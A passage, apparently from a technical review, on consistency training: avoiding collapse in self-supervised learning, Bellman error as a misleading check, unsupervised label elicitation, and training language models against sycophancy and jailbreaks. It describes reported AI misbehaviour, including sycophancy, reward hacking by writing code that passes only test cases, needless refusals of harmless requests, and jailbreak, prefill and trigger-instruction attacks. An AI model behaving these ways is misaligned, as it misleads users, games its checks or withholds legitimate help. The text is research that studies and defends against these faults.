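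This doesn't work for probabilities. The right probability may be 0.3 for both rain in Oslo tomorrow and a home win in Madrid, and a loss that pushes the two answers apart would make at least one of them worse. It suits written answers better. A trainer could ask for advice on eight problems, each in two wordings, and have a checker pair up the answers to the same problem. If the model told everyone to consult a professional, the checker could pair the answers correctly only by chance. The model could still pass the test by repeating the question at the start of each answer, so the trainer would have to remove such clues before matching.

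Another remedy is to penalise low variety. Let s be the standard deviation of a forecaster's answers to a batch of unrelated claims. A penalty of max(0, 0.2 − s) is zero when s is at least 0.2 and rises to 0.2 when all the answers are the same. Some image methods have a similar rule. SwAV, for example, sorts images into clusters and requires each batch to use the clusters evenly.

The right amount of variety depends on the questions. Forecasts for a batch of fair coin flips should not vary at all. A forecaster could also satisfy the penalty by using the first letter of each claim's subject to give half of the claims 0.3 and the other half 0.7. Enforcing variety is safer when the trainer knows how much there should be. If every yes/no question appears together with its negation, exactly half of the correct answers are "yes". Requiring the two answers to differ then rules out answering "Yes"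 to every question, which the medical image model did.

### Stop-gradient and slow teachers

Chen and He showed that an image network can avoid collapse with no labels, no unrelated images and no variety penalty. Their method, SimSiam, works as follows:

1. Make two altered copies of an image and run the same network on both.
2. Pass the output for one copy through a small extra network, the predictor, which tries to match the output for the other copy.
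3. Apply a stop-gradient to that other output.
4. Do the same with the two copies exchanged, average the two losses and update the weights.

They measured what the network had learned by freezing it and training a simple classifier on its representations to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object. The classifier was right 67.7% of the time. When they removed only the stop-gradient, accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance, and the network's output became the same for every image. Removing only the predictor also gave 0.1%.

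The failure without a predictor is a warning for anyone who trains on a battery, because a stop-gradient applied evenly to both sides has the same effect as a lower learning rate. Suppose a claim gets 0.7 in one wording and 0.5 in another, and the loss is (y₁ − y₂)² = 0.04. Its slopes with respect to the two answers are 0.4 and −0.4. If each answer is held fixed in turn and each half of the loss gets a weight of ½, the slopes become 0.2 and −0.2, so the update goes in the same direction at half the size. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) repeats this explanation for the collapse. Chen and He found that fixing only one side also fails without the predictor.

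A forecaster has no obvious place for a predictor. In image training, the representation is only an input to a later classifier, so it can differ from the predictor's output. But the user of a forecaster needs the probability itself, such as 0.7.

BYOL, the method introduced in *Bootstrap your own latent*, takes its targets from a second copy of the network, called the teacher. The teacher receives no gradient. According to *BYOL for Audio* (2021), its weights ξ follow the weights θ of the trained network by

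ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ

With τ = 0.99, the teacher moves 1% of the way toward the student at each step, so after 100 steps its starting weights still make up 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the average. This steadies the targets, but it doesn't seem to be what prevents collapse. Without the slow teacher, BYOL first reached an accuracy of 0.3%, but it later reached 66.9% when the predictor was made to learn ten times faster.

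It is less clear why SimSiam works. Chen and He suggest that it alternates between two simpler problems, estimating a target for each image and fitting the network to those targets. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) attributes its success to a part of the gradient that counteracts whatever all the outputs have in common. In both explanations, the constant output still has the lowest possible loss, but training doesn't reach it.

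For a battery, a frozen teacher protects better against trivial answers. With τ = 1, the targets are pseudo-labels from the original model, so a constant answer has a high loss unless the original answers were constant too. However, these targets also preserve the original model's mistakes. Training on them may change the model's behaviour as well, since Africa and Mani found that fine-tuning models on their own unselected outputs could do so.

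### Closeness to the original model

A trainer can also let the targets change but penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. Pres and colleagues suggest this for consistency training done after a model's other training. They want to prevent a trivial solution in which an overly cautious assistant avoids contradicting itself by committing to very little.

The usual charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a yes/no question with original probability p and new probability q, one version is

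q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The penalty for moving an answer from 0.9 to 0.85 is 0.012, and the penalty for moving it from 0.9 to 0.5 is 0.511, about 42 times as large. This allows small corrections while discouraging collapse to 0.5. But the penalty for moving to 0.5 is much smaller when the original answer was less confident. From 0.55 it is only 0.005, so a model that was unsure about most claims can still drift to 0.5 on all of them. The penalty for changing a confident answer is also the same whether that answer was right or wrong.

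### When agreement spreads correct labels

Even when constant answers are ruled out, training may not make the remaining answers more accurate. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) prove that training does improve accuracy under certain conditions. They start with pseudo-labels, some of them wrong, and train a new classifier both to fit these labels and to give the same label to an input and its altered versions.

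Two inputs are neighbours if permitted alterations can turn both into the same input, as when two questions share a possible rewording. The main condition, expansion, holds with factor c if every small group of inputs in a class, together with its neighbours in that class, is at least c times as large as the group alone. The other condition, separation, requires μ, the share of inputs whose correct label a permitted alteration can change, to be small. In a battery, μ corresponds to the rate of invalid tests.

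Suppose the pseudo-labels are wrong for less than a third of every class, and the expansion factor is above 3. If e is the overall error rate of the pseudo-labels, the best classifier under this objective has an error rate of at most

2e/(c − 1) + 2cμ/(c − 1)

Here c is the smaller of the expansion factor and 1 divided by the error rate in the worst class. With e = 10% in every class, an expansion factor of 6 and μ = 0.5%, the limit is 4% + 1.2% = 5.2%, about half the original error.

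To see why this works, suppose 10 of the 100 inputs in a class have wrong pseudo-labels. With an expansion factor of 6, the 10 and their neighbours number at least 60, so at least 50 correctly labelled inputs are connected to them. The classifier can make all of these agree by departing from either the 10 wrong pseudo-labels or the 50 right ones, and departing from the 10 changes fewer labels.

The argument fails if wrong answers have only wrong neighbours. If a model answers "Sydney" to all six wordings of a question about Australia's capital, agreement has no correct answer to spread. Wei and colleagues give evidence that images satisfy expansion. They searched the images that a generator could produce and found correctly classified ones close to misclassified ones. Claims in a paraphrase battery look much more isolated, since rewording a question about Australia never turns it into one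 about Peru. Larger alterations connect more inputs, but they also raise μ, and at c = 6 each percentage point of μ adds 2.4 points to the limit on the error.

Wei and colleagues also prove a version without pseudo-labels. It needs only an expansion factor above 1, but it adds a variety condition that the classifier must use every class often enough. Even then, the classifier finds the classes only up to their names, so it might separate true claims from false ones perfectly but call the true ones "false". Similarly, a forecaster that replaces every probability p with 1 − p does equally well on paraphrases and negations. Implication tests can expose the swap. If A implies B, probabilities of 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B pass, but the swapped probabilities, 0.7 and 0.5, fail.

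### The Bellman equation as a consistency test

Reinforcement learning has relied on a consistency test for decades. A value function predicts the total reward that an agent will collect from a given situation onwards, multiplying rewards by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. The Bellman equation relates successive predictions:

value now = reward + γ × value at the next step

The difference between the two sides is the Bellman error, which prioritised replay also uses as its score. These tests contain outside information in the form of rewards. If the tests cover every situation and action, only the true values pass them all, so there is no trivial solution.

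In practice, a low violation can still be misleading. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, compared the Bellman error with the value error, the distance between the predicted and true values. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.5 at every step and γ is 0.99. The true value is always 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. Here are two inaccurate value functions:

| Predictions | Value error | Comparison of the two sides | Bellman error |
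|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60 | 10 | 60 against 0.5 + 0.99 × 60 = 59.9 | 0.1 |
| 51 and 49 in turn | 1 | 51 against 0.5 + 0.99 × 49 = 49.01 | 1.99 |

The predictions that are ten times further from the truth have a Bellman error about twenty times smaller. Both sides of the Bellman equation contain nearly the same mistake, so most of it cancels. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that with γ = 0.99, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

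Missing data make it easier for wrong values to pass. Suppose there are no rewards, so every true value is 0, and the data contain a step from situation X to situation Y but no step out of Y. Values of 99 for X and 100 for Y pass the only available test exactly, because 99 = 0 + 0.99 × 100. Multiplying both values by the same number gives another pair that passes.

Fujimoto and colleagues then trained value functions for simulated robots in two ways. Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) adjusts both sides of the equation until they agree. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) holds the prediction for the next step fixed as a target and refreshes it at intervals. The data came either from the expert controller whose value they wanted to know or from noisy versions of it. These are the results without noise and with the most noise:

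| Robot and data | BRM: Bellman error | BRM: value error | FQE: Bellman error | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noisy | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, expert | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noisy | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

The Bellman errors are mean squares, and the value errors are fractions of the average true value. On the noisy Humanoid data, BRM's Bellman error was almost 7,000 times smaller than FQE's, but its value error was six times larger. FQE had the smaller value error on every noisy dataset, for all five robots.

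The fixed target helps because the update can't change it to fit the current prediction. The target is also worth copying because it includes a real reward, and γ shrinks any error in the prediction for the next step. Fujimoto and colleagues show that one round of FQE reduces the worst error in the data if the target is accurate enough relative to the current predictions. The answers to two paraphrases offer no such advantage unless one is better founded than the other, for example because the model reasoned at length before giving it.

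Among value functions trained by the same algorithm on the expert's own data, a smaller Bellman error went with a smaller value error, but across algorithms it often didn't. By analogy, a falling violation may be a reasonable sign of progress within one training run on a battery of tests, but comparing violations is a poor way to decide which of two training methods produced the more accurate model.

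### Labels that predict one another

Logical rules alone don't exclude enough answers. Suppose a battery contains 1,000 pairs of claims of the form "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", and exactly one claim in each pair must be true. This rule permits 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways of labelling the claims, nearly all of them worthless.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, narrow this down by adding mutual predictability. They use a pretrained model, one without further training as an assistant. For each example, they show it all the other examples with their labels and record the logarithm of the probability it gives to the remaining label. The sum of these logarithms is the mutual predictability P. If I is the number of logical conflicts, the score of a whole set of labels is

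U = αP − I

where α is a weight. One of their illustrations has four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

If claims 2 and 4 are true, the labels follow a single idea, and a model given the labels for one pair can predict those for the other. If 2 and 3 are true, the labels obey the logical rule but follow no obvious idea. If 1 and 3 are true, the labels are regular but reversed, and the model assigns them a lower probability because it learned what "harmless" means in pretraining. Agreement alone can't determine which label is which, so the method relies on pretraining for that.

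Mutual predictability also has a trivial solution, because if every label is "True", each one is easy to predict from the others. The logical rule is meant to prevent this. When Wen and colleagues removed it, the labels collapsed to a trivial solution almost every time on comparisons of chatbot answers, but rarely on questions about common misconceptions. For mathematics and misconceptions, their rule was only that two different answers to one question can't both be true, which still allows every label to be "False".

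Since no computer can try every labelling, they search for a good one with a procedure called internal coherence maximisation (ICM):

1. Give random labels to a few examples, such as eight.
2. Pick an example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
3. If this creates a logical conflict, try the permitted combinations for the conflicting pair and keep the one with the highest score.
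4. Accept the new labels if U rises. If it falls, accept them only with a probability that shrinks with the size of the drop and as the search goes on.
5. Repeat from step 2, then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

The table compares the accuracy of models fine-tuned on these labels with that of models fine-tuned on reference labels. The reference labels come from crowd workers for the comparison of chatbot answers, and are the correct labels for the other tasks. The last column gives results for contrast-consistent search (CCS), an earlier method that looks for a direction in a model's internal activations that satisfies logical consistency.

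| Task | Reference labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematical solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Better of two chatbot answers | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which blogger is male | 80.5% | 79.7% | not reported |

On the blog task, human annotators were only about 60% accurate, so the model's labels were better than theirs. The gap between ICM and CCS can't all be due to mutual predictability, because ICM fine-tunes the whole model and CCS only reads from it. Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with correct labels that they had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. Models did better with ICM's labels, which suggests that its errors were less disruptive than random ones.

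They also used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers, then trained a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, on those labels. They used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. The comparison used another reward model from Anthropic, where most of the team worked, as the judge.

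*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods can work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, with the pretrained model as the prior, and proves that self-improvement succeeds when this prior approximates the data-generating process well. It therefore calls the whole pipeline semi-supervised. The search for labels uses no outside answers, but the model that scores them was pretrained on recorded text.

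ICM can't label examples by a concept that the model didn't learn in pretraining. Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and used ICM to label which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. Good human labels can also add knowledge that the model lacks. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the reward model trained on ICM's 5,000 labels beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6% on average but did worse than one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two especially hard sets of questions, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

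## Training language models to ignore irrelevant cues

A sycophantic model changes its answer to suit the user's opinion. In a jailbreak, a model complies with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse because the user has disguised it, for instance as part of a story. The same type of consistency test covers both faults. It compares the model's answers to a clean prompt, which contains only the request, and a wrapped prompt, which adds an irrelevant cue. The two answers should be the same.

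When two prompts differ only by an irrelevant cue, the trainer can use the answer to the clean prompt as the target. That answer is usually the better one, because the cue can only mislead the model. With two paraphrases, the trainer has no such reason to prefer either answer.

### Copying the clean answer

Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) in 2024. It turns the comparison into ordinary fine-tuning:

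1. Collect clean prompts, such as "What is the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18?"
2. Add a cue to each one, for instance by putting "I think the answer is 8" in front of the question.
3. Let the current model answer the clean prompts, and store its answers.
4. Fine-tune the model to give the stored answers to the wrapped prompts.

Suppose the model correctly answers 6 to the clean prompt, but gives 6 a probability of 0.3 when the cue is added. The loss is −ln 0.3 = 1.20, and it falls to 0.11 if training raises the probability to 0.9. For a longer answer, the loss is the sum of one such term for each token (a word or part of a word).

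Like a frozen teacher, the stored answers help prevent trivial solutions but preserve the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly answers 9 to the clean prompt, BCT trains it to answer 9 whatever the user suggests.

If the clean answers might be harmful, the trainer has to filter them. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained the model to resist jailbreaks using only requests that it refused when clean but answered when wrapped in a jailbreak. This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on how readily the model refused requests before training.

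A trainer could also fine-tune on an existing collection of good answers. Irpan and colleagues point out two ways such a collection goes out of date. Specification staleness occurs when the developer changes the rules. If a developer decides that a model should explain how to dispose of old medicines, training on a collection full of refusals still reinforces the old policy. Capability staleness occurs when the answers come from a weaker model, and training on them can make a stronger model worse. BCT avoids both problems by having the current model write new answers just before training. This only works if the model already follows the new policy when the prompt is clean.

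### Matching the activations

The trainer can also compare the model's internal computations before it writes anything. A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. The numbers after a given layer are the token's activations at that layer.

Irpan and colleagues first checked whether these activations matter. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on a clean question. Then they ran the model on the wrapped version and replaced its activations with the recorded ones, a technique called activation patching. The model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching. Patching a single layer in the middle of the network raised the rate to only 65%.

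Patching requires someone to supply the clean version of every prompt, which is impractical once people are using the model. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead changes the weights so that the model produces similar activations by itself. Its loss is

average over tokens t and layers l of ‖h(wrapped) − sg(h₀(clean))‖²

Here h stands for the activations under the current weights, h₀ for those under the original weights, and sg for a stop-gradient. Suppose the activations are just two numbers, (1, 2) for the clean prompt and (1.5, 1) for the wrapped one. The loss is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25. Its gradient with respect to the wrapped activations is (1, −2), so a descent step of size 0.1 moves them to (1.4, 1.2) and lowers the loss to 0.8. Without the stop-gradient, training could also move the clean activations toward the wrapped ones, and the misleading cue would then change how the model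 handles clean prompts.

ACT compares activations at tokens that appear in both prompts. Irpan and colleagues use the longest ending that the prompts share, because training on every position was unstable. If "I think the answer is 8" comes before the question, the shared ending includes the whole question. The activations on the question still differ between the prompts, because later tokens can draw on earlier ones. If the cue comes last, the shared ending may shrink to the marker that closes the prompt. Irpan and colleagues expected this to weaken ACT against jailbreaks that add text at the end, but ACT still made those jailbreaks succeed less often.

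ACT does not use written answers, so it avoids the problem of stale ones. However, activations can be large, and even a small gradient on them can change a model's behaviour considerably. Irpan and colleagues therefore multiplied the ACT loss by 0.0001.

### Results on sycophancy

They tested both methods on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much more capable commercial model at the time. The baselines included fine-tuning on stale answers and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. For DPO, they used the model's clean answer as the preferred answer and its wrapped answer as the rejected one.

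For sycophancy, they trained on multiple-choice questions with a cue in which the user favoured a wrong option. They tested on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. In the table, "resists" is the share of questions on which the model did not follow a wrong suggestion, and "accuracy" is the share of correct answers when there was no suggestion:

| Training | Gemma 3 27B, resists | Gemma 3 27B, accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash, resists | Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy |
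|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Stale answers | 73.0% | 79.7% | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| DPO | 72.5% | 82.9% | 73.0% | 89.6% |
| ACT | 80.1% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| BCT | 79.5% | 82.3% | 89.2% | 89.1% |

Both consistency methods clearly helped Gemma 3 27B without reducing its accuracy. Gemini was already good at resisting suggestions, so BCT raised its resistance by only 3.2 percentage points and ACT's gain was within the margin of error. Both methods also lowered Gemini's accuracy slightly. DPO did best on the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, where it raised resistance from 48.9% to 72.0%, but it made Gemini more sycophantic.

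Training on the stale answers, which came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, reduced Gemini's accuracy by almost 24 points. This is strong evidence against using old answers from a much weaker model. Irpan and colleagues leave open whether the drop came from errors in those answers or from their unfamiliar style.

The test also can't distinguish between ignoring the user's opinion and avoiding it. The suggestions were wrong in both training and testing, so a model that learned never to pick the user's option would score perfectly. Testing the model on questions where the user suggests the right option would reveal this habit, but measuring its accuracy on questions without suggestions wouldn't.

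### Results on jailbreaks

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues started from known harmful requests and disguised them, for example with role-play or by hiding them among harmless requests. They then measured how often such attacks succeeded on two test sets, ClearHarm and WildGuardTest. Two more sets, XSTest and WildJailbreak, contained harmless requests that look dangerous, and here the model should answer. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

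| Training | Attacks succeed, ClearHarm | Attacks succeed, WildGuardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Stale answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

BCT blocked nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but Gemini also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak. Some other BCT settings showed a milder trade-off. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would fix the needless refusals, but they left such requests out to compare the methods in isolation. The two harmless sets are small, with 86 and 105 requests. They are also deliberately difficult, so an ordinary user would see fewer needless refusals than these figures suggest.

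ACT was far less effective against jailbreaks on the newer models. On Gemma 3 4B, it lowered their success rate on ClearHarm from 88.8% to 72.4%, while BCT lowered it to 33.7%. ACT was much more effective on Gemma 2 27B, where it lowered the rate from 71.3% to 13.5% and the model answered slightly more of the harmless requests than before.

Here the case for fresh answers was weaker. The newer Gemini answered significantly more of the harmless WildJailbreak requests after training on stale answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash than after BCT. On Gemma 3 4B, ClearHarm attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time after training on stale answers, less often than after BCT. The older models in these comparisons were only one generation behind, which may explain why their answers did little damage. In all three models that Irpan and colleagues compared, MMLU accuracy was still 0.5 to 1.6 points lower after training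 on stale answers than after BCT.

Another language model judged whether each response was harmful or a refusal. When the researchers checked deliberately difficult cases by hand, they agreed with its verdicts on harmful responses 91% of the time and on needless refusals 79%. The losses in helpfulness are therefore less certain than the gains in safety.

BCT and ACT also change the model in different ways. During BCT on Gemma 3 4B, the activations for clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart, even though the answers became more alike. During ACT, the activations moved closer together but the BCT loss hardly fell. Applying both methods to Gemini gave almost the same result as BCT alone, perhaps because ACT had a tiny weight.

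### Attention and MLP layers

A transformer layer has two parts, and the trainer can compare either one instead of the residual stream. The first, attention, lets each token draw information from itself and earlier tokens. Several attention heads work in parallel, and each divides a total weight of 1 among those tokens. The second, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes each token separately. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* introduces a training method for each part.

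Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares how the heads distribute their weight, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages two distributions and measures how far each one is from the average. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between "48" and "18" when the prompt is clean. When the user suggests 8, the head gives 0.4 to each of those numbers and 0.2 to the suggestion. The divergence is 0.075. It would be zero if the suggestion did not change how the head divides its attention.

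MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the activations inside the MLP by cosine distance, which depends on their direction but not their size. For example, the distance between (1, 2) and (2, 4) is 0, and the distance between (1, 2) and (2, 1) is 0.2. On Gemma 3 4B, training with cosine distance reduced the cue's effect by 87%, compared with 69% for squared distance and 33% for squared distance between normalised activations.

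Both methods freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional weights in the attention. Switching these off gives the original model, which supplies the clean targets. MLPCT therefore changes the MLP's inputs but not its weights.

Averaged over five models, AttCT reduced the effect of sycophantic cues to about 2% of its original size on new prompts like those used in training, and MLPCT reduced it to 19%. Both did better than BCT, while ACT did best when the cues appeared in MMLU questions. However, none of the methods solved a separate sycophancy benchmark from Anthropic. After AttCT removed 99% of the effect on MMLU in Gemma 3 4B, the model still gave sycophantic answers 76.6% of the time on that benchmark, so learning to ignore one kind of cue evidently didn't stop it from agreeing with users in general.

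The researchers tried alternating AttCT with an anchor, training that kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary text, but in this case the anchor made the results worse. A modest share of anchor training raised the measured bias on new sycophancy prompts from 0.023 to 0.102, and a large share raised it to 0.279. They had added the anchor because the model was becoming incoherent, but later traced the incoherence to an unrelated bug.

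### Attacks that leave nothing to compare

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's response, so that the model seems to have already agreed to a harmful request. This text comes after the prompt, and tokens can't attend to later ones, so the prompt tokens have the same activations and attention weights as they would without the attack. Methods that compare shared prompt tokens therefore start with a loss of zero and provide no training signal.

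BCT can still help because it trains the model's predictions after the attacker's text. It moves the predictions along that text towards the probabilities that the model gives to each possible first token of its response when nobody has written an opening. In the experiments, BCT removed all the additional compliance that prefill attacks had caused, with some help from a small loss on examples of refusals, which the researchers added to prevent collapse.

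The activation methods also failed on frustration, which is another fault in the response. After a user repeatedly rejects their answers, Gemma models can write replies that sound distressed. BCT nearly eliminated these replies in Gemma 3 27B by training it on calm answers from the original model, edited to fit the tone. ACT, MLPCT and AttCT made the replies more distressed.

BCT also generalised to new personas in one experiment. The wrapped prompts contained harmless facts about a person's life, and after 32 such facts a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model often answered as if it were that person. With harmful figures such as Stalin, it did so 93% of the time, and a judge gave its answers to ethical questions an average of 11 out of 100. After BCT with facts about Hitler alone, the model adopted none of the 44 personas and scored 100 with each. Training with facts about Gandhi worked equally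 well, so the model had apparently learned to ignore personas in general. MLPCT also stopped the model from adopting personas but lowered the score for harmless figures from 90 to 60. The four test questions were among the 19 used in training, so these results don't show whether BCT generalises to new questions.

The cue can also be a trigger that a model learned earlier. Some developers who have to train on harmful examples add an instruction asking for the harmful behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction and behaves normally without it. The model may still behave harmfully if someone later repeats the instruction. BCT trained three models to give the same answers with the instruction as without it. Their rate of harmful answers when prompted with the instruction fell almost to zero, and reworded versions of the instruction also lost most of their effect.

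Training against one fault sometimes made another worse. This table shows results for Gemma 3 27B, where lower is better in every column. Sycophancy is relative to the untrained model, jailbreaks are the share of attacks that succeed, frustration is a judge's score averaged over the conversation, and prefill is the additional compliance caused by the attack:

| Trained against | Sycophancy | Jailbreaks | Frustration | Prefill |
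|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy, with MLPCT | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks, with BCT | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration, with BCT | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The model that learned to stay calm under rejection complied with far more jailbreaks. The researchers suggest that it had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which helps with a frustrated user but not with a harmful request. Training against jailbreaks reduced all the other faults but not compliance with jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues, however, had used BCT to reduce the success rate of ClearHarm attacks on Gemma 3 27B from 76.4% to 11.0%. How well BCT works against jailbreaks evidently depends on details of the training as well as on the method.

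### When the clean answers are already bad

All these methods treat the model's own behaviour as the standard, so their effect depends on how good that behaviour is. Africa and Mani, at the UK AI Security Institute, studied this in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They applied seven consistency methods to 108 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. The organisms came from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and each had one of four faults:

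- Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing the task, for example by writing code that only works for the test cases.
- Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow kind of bad example, in this case risky financial advice.
- Spurious correlation is reliance on a misleading pattern, here a link between the word "ambiance" and favourable restaurant reviews.
- Sycophancy was agreement with a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors. The training examples contained only users who were right, but the models learned to confirm wrong answers too.

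Two of the seven methods were BCT and ACT. In the other five, the model labelled new prompts with its own answers, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on them:

- Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest average log-probability per token.
- Diverse decoding generates three answers in different ways and lets a separate ranking model choose.
- Multi-view consistency keeps a direct answer if it agrees with a step-by-step answer or one in a structured format.
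- Self-refinement asks the model to improve its first draft.
- Self-rewarding asks the model to score its answer from 0 to 5 and adds the score to the training text.

Africa and Mani give a total of 602 runs, but their results tables add up to 682. The difference arises because the text counts 80 runs for ACT and BCT together, while the tables list 80 for each. This table shows the average change in the rate of each fault, in percentage points, and the share of runs in which any of the seven methods reduced it:

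| Fault | Average rate before | Change with ACT | Change with BCT | Runs with a reduction, all methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −55.2 | −48.5 | 63.4% |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −17.2 | −17.5 | 71.9% |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | +9.5 | −13.2 | 49.7% |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +18.8 | +10.0 | 24.7% |

ACT and BCT greatly reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but on average they increased sycophancy. ACT did so more consistently, reducing sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT reduced it in 7 of 20, a result that could be due to chance.

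The reductions may partly reflect damage to the models. In one table, average MMLU accuracy is 28.2% after ACT and 25.7% after BCT, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with about 52% after the other methods. However, a table that breaks the results down by model gives much lower accuracy for those other methods, so the figures conflict. If the low scores for ACT and BCT are correct, some of these models may have stopped exploiting tests because they could no longer do most tasks.

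### Is selection to blame?

Some consistency methods generate several answers and train the model on the highest-scoring one. Africa and Mani prove that if higher-scoring answers are more often misaligned, choosing the highest can't reduce misalignment and usually increases it. If higher-scoring answers are less often misaligned, the effect is reversed. Generating more answers never weakens either effect.

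Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half get a low one. Of the high-scoring answers, 60% are misaligned, compared with 20% of the low-scoring ones, so 40% are misaligned overall. If the trainer samples three answers and keeps the best, a low-scoring answer wins only when all three have low scores, which happens 1/8 of the time. The misalignment rate among the selected answers is therefore

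7/8 × 60% + 1/8 × 20% = 55%

If the two rates were the other way round, selection would lower misalignment from 40% to 25%.

Africa and Mani then measured this relationship and found that it was usually weak. In one case, they sorted a large model's answers into ten groups by score, and the rate of reward hacking varied only from 47% to 56% between groups, so no rule for choosing by score could have changed the average by more than nine points. They also varied the number of candidates for an 8-billion-parameter model. With self-rewarding, reward hacking fell by 22.0% with one candidate, which leaves nothing to select, but by only 7.3% with sixteen. They concluded that selection was probably not the main cause of the changes. Training on self-generated answers may shift the model's behaviour even without selection.

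In a control called greedy self-training, models were fine-tuned on the single answer they produced by always taking the most probable next token, with no scoring, comparison or filtering. On average, this reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points (with reductions in 70% of runs) and emergent misalignment by 0.8 points (80% of runs). Training a model on its own answers can therefore change its behaviour, but this explains only part of the effect. In matched runs, diverse decoding and BCT reduced reward hacking by 28.9 and 34.4 points more than the control.

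Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points with the control and rose by an average of 4.1 points with the five labelling methods. Africa and Mani see this as evidence that selection or scoring causes the increase, but the results for individual methods fit that explanation poorly. The largest increases came from self-refinement (7.8 points) and self-rewarding (6.0 points), neither of which chose among several answers. Diverse decoding, which did, reduced sycophancy slightly. It seems safer to conclude that something in the additional steps encourages sycophancy. Even this is uncertain, because most of the labelling methods also sampled answers more randomly than the control did, and only multi-view consistency differed significantly from the control in matched comparisons.

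Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens brittle faults and strengthens coherent ones. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, whereas reward hacking took many forms. To measure this, they gave two models of different sizes the same prompts. The models' answers diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But disagreement between two models is only indirect evidence of how stable a fault is within one of them. The pattern also changed in the largest models. All ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models reduced emergent misalignment but increased reward hacking, by 23 points on average. Africa and Mani suspect that larger models hack rewards more coherently, but ten runs are too few to establish this.

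### Why the sycophancy results differ

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy, while Africa and Mani found that both increased it on average. The models' clean answers probably explain the difference. When BCT succeeds completely, the model shows a fault as often on wrapped prompts as it did on clean ones before training. If 5% of its clean answers and 30% of its wrapped answers have the fault, training reduces the wrapped rate to 5%. If the clean rate is 80% and the wrapped rate is 60%, training raises the wrapped rate to 80%.

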